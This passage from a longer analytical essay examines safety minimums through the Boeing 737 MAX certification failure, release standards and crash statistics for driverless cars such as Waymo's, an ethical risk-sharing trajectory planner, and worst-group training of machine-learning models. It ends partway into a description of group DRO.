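These figures limit the probability of a scenario, but they are easy to convert into the risk to a person. If an aircraft reached the whole allowance of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, a passenger who flew 100 hours a year would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000, the same as the Dutch limit for floods.

The FAA does not rely on the number alone, because failure rates are uncertain. Designers must also assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and make sure the aircraft survives. This is a worst-case rule applied to a limited list of scenarios.

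A function's grade therefore decides how much backup it needs. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 200,000 flight hours. If the result is only major, one sensor is enough. If the result is hazardous, the sensor fails 50 times too often. If it is catastrophic, the sensor fails 5,000 times too often, and relying on it alone also breaks the ban on single failures. If the system uses two sensors and switches itself off when they disagree, both would have to fail in the same way on the same flight to cause the same result. The chance of that on a two-hour flight is about 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent.

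The grade depends in turn on what the pilots can be expected to do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the guidance in force when Boeing developed the MAX, let a manufacturer take credit for the crew's response if pilots could correct the failure in the time available without exceptional skill or strength. The FAA did not think anyone could meaningfully estimate the probability of pilot error, so a manufacturer could take either full credit or none. The manufacturer proposed the grade and then sought the FAA's agreement.

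### New engines on an old airliner

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace the 737. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, and Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737 instead, which was quicker. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

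A derivative aircraft has a large commercial advantage if pilots of the previous model can fly it after a short computer course. Simulator sessions are expensive, and an airline with hundreds of 737s would have had to schedule them for thousands of pilots. Boeing made avoiding them a design objective. In a 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, or $150 million on Southwest's initial order of 150.

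### MCAS and its single sensor

The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, the engine casings produced extra lift that pushed the nose up further. As a result, the control column did not become heavier in the way certification rules require. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

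The first version of MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed turns. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed similar handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover them and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow aircraft approaching a stall does not produce high g-forces.

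After this change, one false reading could set off MCAS in ordinary flight. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. It could also activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected the tail's position, so a persistent false reading could push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew for a runaway tail trim. Boeing's simulator tests of the malfunction moved the tail but did not reproduce the other effects of a broken vane, such as a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings. These effects would have made it harder for pilots to work out what was wrong.

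Boeing had evidence that four seconds might be too short. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had passed this on to the FAA. One slow response does not establish how pilots in general would react, but it was a reason to test more crews, because a hazard's classification depends on how severe its outcome is.

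Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training further weakened the assumption that pilots would counter MCAS, because most of them had never heard of it. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials responsible for training did not know at the time that MCAS had been extended to low speeds.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a wrongly calibrated angle-of-attack vane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the pilots countered it until the aircraft dived into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them identify the problem, and they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

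The FAA reminded pilots of the runaway-trim procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA would not have certified a new aircraft with a risk anywhere near that level. For an aircraft already in service, however, it weighed the risk until the repair against the disruption of grounding the fleet.

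On 10 March 2019 a vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. This crew did switch off the tail motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA's signature

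The FAA has long delegated part of its work to manufacturers. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, selected Boeing employees check designs on the FAA's behalf and can approve some of them. Without this system, the FAA would need far more engineers of its own. The employees also often know the aircraft better than any outsider, but they are paid by the company whose designs they check.

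The FAA asked a panel of aviation authorities to examine how this had worked for the MAX. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel included experts from NASA, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not adequately briefed the regulators on MCAS. It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, who had "inadequate awareness" of the system, according to the Insurance Journal (2019).

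The panel concluded that the FAA was too little involved to have properly assessed the checks Boeing proposed (AIN, 2019). It also found that MCAS was not evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents (quoted by Reuters). The danger came from the combination of greater tail movement, repeated activation, reliance on one sensor and an uninformed crew. An engineer who saw only one of these could reasonably have approved it.

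Delegated work can still be checked independently. The FAA had the power to examine any part of it, a power nobody yet has over many AI companies that assess their own models. But the FAA used that power too little on the assumptions that decided the grade.

### How much competition explains

The records show that competition shaped the programme. Boeing chose new engines over a new aircraft after losing ground to Airbus. It also had a contractual reason to avoid simulator training, and its staff acted on it. In 2013, for example, Boeing employees recommended presenting MCAS as an extension of an existing trim function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure. The joint review also found signs of such pressure on the staff who worked on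 the MAX.

Competition may have caused the hazard rating of "major" or the reliance on one sensor, but this is an inference. The engineers may have made an honest mistake, since Boeing had used the same kind of assumption about pilots on earlier aircraft and FAA guidance supported it. Still, each error favoured the schedule and the training objective. A higher rating would have required a redesign, and a prominent warning about MCAS would have needed explaining to pilots. This pattern makes the committee's account plausible, but it cannot show what the engineers would have decided without a competitor.

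The committee's own report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, went further. It blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary had found in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, and it supported delegation.

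According to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), Boeing responded to the House report by saying it had "learned many hard lessons" from the accidents and from its mistakes. Boeing had earlier defended its assumptions about pilots as long-standing industry practice. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as an admission that the regulations were broken, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed within five months.

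The same facts can also be read as showing that the minimum was sound in substance, but the procedure for proving that an aircraft met it was weak. If an MCAS malfunction was catastrophic, an aircraft on which one broken vane could cause it never met the standard, even though the FAA had approved the aircraft. Boeing had followed the procedure for showing compliance and produced a false result.

### How the minimum failed without changing

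The earlier sensor example shows how much depended on the pilots. Suppose again that a vane gives a false reading once in 200,000 flight hours. If the crew is assumed to respond correctly, the failure is classed as major, which is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, so a single vane passes.

If 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, there would be a fatal crash every 20 million hours, 50 times the catastrophic limit. If half failed, there would be one every 400,000 hours, 2,500 times the limit. Three crews are known to have encountered the fault before the grounding, and two lost their aircraft. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but two losses are hard to reconcile with full credit for crew recovery.

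The grade of major meant that Boeing never had to compare MCAS with the figure of 1 in a billion, so no one had to change that figure. A dispute over the figure would have been public and involved every manufacturer, while a disagreement about reaction times could remain in a safety analysis that few people read. A company under commercial pressure is therefore much more likely to weaken a minimum through its assumptions than by changing the number, and it may do so unintentionally.

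A stricter probability limit for catastrophic failures would not have helped much. Even with a limit of 1 in 10 billion, MCAS would still have passed, because its malfunction was classified as major. Testing how much that classification depended on the assumed four-second pilot response would have been more useful. Changing four seconds to ten might have moved the malfunction from major to catastrophic, which would have been reason enough to add the second sensor.

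### The redesign and the new rules

The first two problems in the FAA's review of the redesign were the single sensor and the repeated commands. MCAS now compares both vanes and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than a small amount. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the tail farther than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training, the expense Boeing had worked to avoid. It cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. By most accounts the crisis had cost Boeing about $20 billion, over a hundred times the discount at stake in the initial Southwest order.

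In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Before delegating the approval of a critical new design feature, the FAA must itself review the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. This last provision directly addresses the failure in the MAX case.

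Congress also set a deadline after which the FAA could no longer certify airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Two further versions of the MAX were not ready in time, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet. Keeping the same cockpit in every version was a reasonable argument for the exemption, but it again relied on commonality and cost.

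The FAA has since tightened the technical rules. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added to the regulation a principle previously found in the guidance, that a single failure must not cause a catastrophic failure. Under the accompanying guidance, a manufacturer that relies on pilots to respond to a problem should verify that they will notice it and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, and should consider what happens if they don't. If the manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, it should add a safety margin or show that the result does not depend on that assumption.

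Some of this responded to a 2014 recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, rather than to the MAX. The board had recommended that the FAA make sure manufacturers justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA cites that recommendation in the 2024 rule. It issued its guidance ten years after the recommendation and seven years after certifying the MAX.

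The rule also has limits. It applies to new applications. For changes to older designs, the FAA decides case by case how much of the current standard to require, and the MAX was such a change. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error, so a manufacturer can still assume in its safety analysis that pilots will respond correctly, once it has shown that the task is reasonable. A separate rule, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), extended to aircraft manufacturers, among others, the duty to run a formal system for finding and managing hazards.

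The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In September 2025 it again allowed Boeing to issue final airworthiness certificates for some newly built 737 MAX aircraft, a practice it had stopped in 2019, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing them gives Boeing no authority over the design itself.

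### The case against Boeing

The criminal case concerned what Boeing told the FAA officials responsible for pilot training, not the grade it gave MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation to avoid prosecution. A jury later acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only person charged.

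In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had failed to meet its obligations under the agreement, according to ch-aviation. The two sides negotiated a new one in 2025, worth a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, although he thought the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He said he had no authority to reject it, according to the Insurance Journal (2026).

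Families of the victims appealed. The Fifth Circuit (2026) denied their petitions on 31 March, holding that the Justice Department had not violated their rights. In May it refused to rehear the case, Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Civil claims have continued before juries in Illinois. One jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

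The 2025 agreement does not put an independent monitor inside Boeing. Instead, as Fortune (2025) reports, the company may choose its own compliance consultant.

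## Driverless cars: how safe before release

A driverless car doesn't rely on the kind of human reaction that Boeing misjudged, but its developer still has to show that the car is safe enough to release. Meanwhile, people keep dying in ordinary cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, as saying in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. A regulator could allow driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, although some people would then die in crashes that a better version would have avoided. While it waited for that version, though, other people would die in crashes that even the first one would have avoided.

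### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared projected road deaths if driverless cars were released to consumers once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with deaths if release waited until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their model covered 500 scenarios, which differed in how the cars were introduced, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly they improved.

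Releasing driverless cars early saved more lives than releasing them later in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in all conditions in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

A much simpler calculation shows where a difference of that size can come from. The number of deaths that driverless cars prevent in a year is roughly

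deaths prevented = D × s × g

where D is the number of deaths without them, s their share of all miles driven and g how much safer they are than human drivers. Suppose D is 35,000 and the share grows by 2 percentage points each year after release. Cars released now start out 10 per cent safer and gain 4 points a year until they are 90 per cent safer. Under the stricter policy, the first cars arrive after ten years and are 90 per cent safer from the start.

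| Policy | Deaths prevented in 15 years | Deaths prevented in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 40,000 | 250,000 |
| Wait ten years | 9,000 | 132,000 |
| Release now, but the cars never improve | 8,000 | 33,000 |
| Release now, but adoption is half as fast | 20,000 | 125,000 |

The first two rows show the expected-value argument for early release, which doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. As long as each driverless mile is safer than the human mile it replaces, and early release doesn't slow later adoption or improvement, waiting only loses benefits. Kalra and Groves also assumed that the technology improves with driving experience, as AZPM's *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Could Cost Lives* (2017) notes, so early release leads to better cars sooner. Even if engineers could learn just as much in a laboratory, early release would still be better, provided the cars already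 on the road received the improvements.

The result reverses in the last two rows. Waiting is better over 30 years if early release locks in a mediocre design, or if early crashes frighten so many people that adoption is half as fast.

Kalra and Groves were forecasting a release to consumers, but companies have instead introduced robotaxis city by city. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year.

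Waymo's cars are also far more than 10 per cent safer, with about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. They have therefore passed the lower of the two strict thresholds on injuries, though not yet on deaths. A regulator considering Waymo today doesn't face the study's hard choice, which was about a car only slightly safer than human drivers. The argument about delay now applies mostly to how fast a good service may expand. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state safety officials, made that kind of argument in 2026 in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. The association's chief executive complained that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

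### What the average leaves out

A driverless car can be safer on average and still be more dangerous to some people. Suppose that 15 of every 100 people who die on the road are pedestrians. A driverless car that cut all other deaths by 30 per cent but doubled pedestrian deaths would bring the total down from 100 to 89.5. It would qualify for release under a rule that required a 10 per cent cut in total deaths, even though pedestrians never agreed to the added risk and get none of the convenience.

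Careful drivers have a similar complaint. The average safety record of human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Someone who always drives sober and attentively may be much safer than that average, and could be less safe in a driverless car that only just beats it.

Driverless cars can also fail together, because every car in a fleet runs the same program and may share the same fault, whereas human drivers make their mistakes mostly independently. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). If a fault gave each car a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone on one unusual day, a fleet of 4,000 cars would kill about four people, and a fleet of 4 million would kill about 4,000. It is therefore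 hard to judge from today's small fleets how many people a large one could kill on its worst day.

When driverless cars share software, a fault can affect all of them, but one correction can also reach all of them, which is not possible with human drivers. The need to find faults while the fleet is small is a good reason to expand in stages. It is a weak reason to keep the cars off the road altogether, since some faults only appear there.

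Some harms, such as a delayed ambulance, never appear in crash statistics. The law firm Stewarts mentions a driverless vehicle that blocked emergency medical services near a mass shooting in Texas, and federal investigations into vehicles that illegally passed stationary school buses.

The strongest objection to early release is that it could cost driverless cars public acceptance, which would also delay the better cars that come later. Waymo's cars have killed animals, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes local protests and a San Francisco supervisor's call to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities. In a more serious case in October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing the company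 of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

Cruise's collapse shows that one bad crash, badly handled, can end a programme, but Waymo has since expanded into several more cities. The last row of the table above assumed a backlash that would halve the speed of adoption for thirty years, and nothing so far suggests one that large. A fault that killed many people in one day might cause one.

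### Three rules for release

The least demanding rule is that driverless cars should cause fewer casualties overall than human drivers do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make roads safer than they would be without the cars, which is a version of this rule, and also to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

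If average drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and careful, competent ones cause 0.7, a car that causes 0.9 would reduce deaths but fail the British standard. The standard therefore roughly answers the careful driver's complaint. The requirement for better road safety overall covers the risk that a safe car could still increase deaths by increasing traffic. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent for that to happen, but the real margin is wider. If a driverless mile is 80 per cent safer, each human mile it replaces would have to bring more than four extra driverless miles before crashes increased.

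Britain considered a stricter standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, lists three possible standards that the country's law reform bodies had proposed: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a better record than the average driver's. Everyone who responded wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. In a later consultation, 56 per cent supported the careful and competent standard and 39 per cent opposed it, some because they thought it too low and others because they doubted that the cars could meet it.

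The department kept the "careful and competent" standard. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would go beyond international rules and delay the safety benefits. Kalra and Groves make essentially the same argument about delay, but for a less strict minimum. But the department also cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could considerably increase public support. If so, a stricter rule might delay the first cars but speed up their adoption.

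The draft describes careful and competent driving by the car's behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law, rather than by a crash rate. There are ten proposed principles, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The main advantage of this approach is that an examiner can check behaviour before release. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the cars together will be as safe as careful drivers. That doesn't quite follow, because a car might make no mistakes in a long driving test and still have a fault that appears only at an unusual ramp closure. The Act partly allows for this by requiring the government to assess the fleet's performance every year. The full framework should be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

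The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless cars on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls it the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, as European Union rules have required since 2022. Under the UN text, as a general concept, a system should also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is much the same standard as in the British draft. The department expected the UN regulation to come into force in early 2027.

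The UN rule differs more in the kind of evidence it requires. The manufacturer presents a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The rule sets no single performance number to meet. UN News (2026) reports that the manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible and keep monitoring the cars after release. GlobalAutoRegs, which publishes records of the negotiations, says that the rules rely on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

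"Unreasonable" is as open to interpretation as "gross" disproportion, which HSE leaves undefined. A safety case can also fail as Boeing's analysis did, by relying on an assumption that nobody outside the company examines closely. Monitoring after release is an important part of the rule because it can expose a false assumption that the auditors missed.

### How many miles without a death

Regulators rely on behaviour and argument partly because road deaths are too rare to measure before release. If a car kills at a rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without killing anyone is e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still compatible with such a record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

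e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this calculation well known. At the time, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to travel 3 divided by 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

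At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Automotive Fleet. Even with no deaths, that distance would have shown only that the fatality rate was below 230 per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before release.

A policy of releasing cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers is hard to apply, because the smaller the improvement, the more driving it takes to distinguish it from chance. If a car causes 10 per cent fewer deaths, it would take more than 20 billion miles of driving to have an even chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. A much safer car would need far fewer miles. A regulator who adopted this policy therefore could not use deaths to confirm the improvement before release, and would have to use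 more frequent events, such as injuries, or trust a model.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's latest figures cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. They compare the crashes Waymo must report to NHTSA with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. The human rates are weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and the human injury-crash rate is adjusted for the 32 per cent of such crashes that people never report to the police. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to people inside or outside the Waymo.

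| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even if luck kept it low, the true reduction would be at least about 85 per cent. Some crashes may be missing from that row, because Waymo classes them as unknown until it obtains the police report.

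Pedestrians have gained more than almost anyone in these cities, so the good average does not hide a worse outcome for them. The smallest improvement is in rear-end collisions, where injuries fell by only 48 per cent. These collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the Waymo is usually the car in front. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded IIHS, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them.

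IIHS did its own comparison, which matters because the other one comes from Waymo itself. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies between 2021 and 2024 and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over some 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer with injuries. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

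The results vary by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had few miles of data. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the choice of human benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's weighted human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while its own cars have fairly similar rates in the two cities. Weighting by location makes sense because busy streets are more dangerous, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on it.

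The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it does not represent a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a separate rate for sober, attentive drivers because it has no reliable data on how many miles they drive. In an insurance study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

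There is no comparable record for other companies because they do not publish how far their cars drive without a human. IIHS could therefore count Cruise's and Zoox's crashes but could not calculate their crash rates. Its president said current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

Even Waymo's record does not yet show that its cars match the old national death rate. If nobody had died in its 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which is slightly too high to show this. But a man died in January 2025 when a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. Counting that death raises the bound to about 1.75. In August 2026, after the period Waymo analysed,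 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Neither crash is much evidence of how well the Waymo was driving, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include both, as it includes similar deaths in crashes involving human drivers. The national rate isn't the right benchmark either, because it covers rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful result on deaths alone, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

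The large drop in serious injuries is good evidence that deaths have fallen too, since both have much the same causes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Neither kind of evidence can rule out a fault that seldom injures anyone but is deadly when it does, particularly at freeway speeds, which the comparison leaves out.

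### Dividing the risk between road users

A release rule concerns the overall outcome of millions of trips. On each trip, the car's software also divides risk between people, for example in how much room it leaves a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. Passengers have an interest in a car that protects them first, and so does a company that wants their business. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that takes everyone's risk into account.

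The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1 that depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact. It ignores age and sex. It then adds up a risk cost:

risk cost = w_B × B + w_E × E + w_M × M − w_B × R

- B is the average risk across all road users.
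- E is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- R is the part of the risk for which road users are themselves responsible, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

The w's are weights. Normally the planner adds penalties for discomfort and lost time and takes the path with the lowest total. It also has a maximum acceptable risk, and it allows a path that exceeds the maximum only if there is no better one. This works like a floor constraint with an exception, which a car needs because it cannot always stop and abandon the trip. The maximum must be above zero, or the car would never move.

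Geisslinger and colleagues describe M as priority for the worst-off, following Rawls. It is closer to maximin over scenarios, because it depends on the worst possible injury, however unlikely. The person who could suffer that injury may not be the person with the highest risk. M is also on a different scale from the other terms. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.0005, but with γ at 1 it adds 0.5 to M. Equal weights therefore don't give the principles equal influence, and the choice of γ may matter more than the weights.

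The researchers ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They left out the principle of responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weights. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

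Geisslinger and colleagues examined the 100 highest risks for each group and found that the ethical planner exposed everyone to less risk than the standard one did. Compared with the selfish planner, it left the car's own risk about the same or slightly higher but made other road users considerably safer, especially pedestrians and cyclists. These two groups still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more. In the crashes that occurred in the simulation, however, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attributed to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

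They tested no other weights, but the formula shows how the winners would change. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways, with risks given in millionths:

| Manoeuvre | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Swing wide | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If only average risk counts, the car passes close to the cyclist. If equality of risk gets more than an eighth of the weight given to the average, the car swings wide, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the passenger's by more. Many people would accept that, since only the passenger chose to ride in the car.

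Equality can also lead to a choice that helps nobody. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist 6, while another gives them 4 and 6. With equal weights on the average and the difference, the first scores 3.5 + 5 = 8.5 and the second 5 + 2 = 7, where lower is better. If the two are otherwise alike, the planner picks the second, which makes the passenger's risk four times as high without making the cyclist any safer. A limit on each person's risk avoids this problem, because raising someone's risk never makes a path more acceptable.

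Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum risk to a social consensus among road users, but also suggest that countries, or even individuals, might choose their own. Variation between cultures may be defensible, but if each car owner chose, owners could raise the risk to cyclists for their own benefit.

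## Machine-learning models trained for the worst-served group

In the driverless-car planner, engineers wrote the trade-off between road users into a formula. Most machine-learning models get their trade-offs from training instead. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss over many examples, where loss measures how wrong an answer is. Every example counts equally, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result.

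For example, a developer might choose among three models for a population in which 95 per cent of cases belong to group 1 and 5 per cent to group 2.

| Model | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Average accuracy | Errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 390 |
| B | 94% | 88% | 93.7% | 630 |
| C | 85% | 85% | 85% | 1,500 |

Ordinary training favours model A, which has the highest average accuracy but is wrong in two out of five group 2 cases. Maximin picks the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group it serves least well. That model is B, at 88 per cent, compared with 85 for C and 60 for A. Requiring at least 80 per cent accuracy for each group also leads to B, because B and C both meet the floor and B has the better average. Per 10,000 cases, moving from A to B prevents 140 errors in group 2 and causes 380 in group 1.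 B would have a higher average accuracy than A only if group 2 made up more than an eighth of the population.

### Recognising the water instead of the bird

A model can serve a small group badly even when it could have served everyone well, because training rewards shortcuts that work for most examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with Waterbirds, a set of images they made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. They trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds usually appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background scores well on average but fails on those images.

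Their other two datasets had the same structure. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, models had to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, models had to classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Words such as "never" were strongly correlated with contradiction, so a model could easily misclassify a valid inference that contained one.

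Sagawa and colleagues trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which applies maximin to groups of examples:

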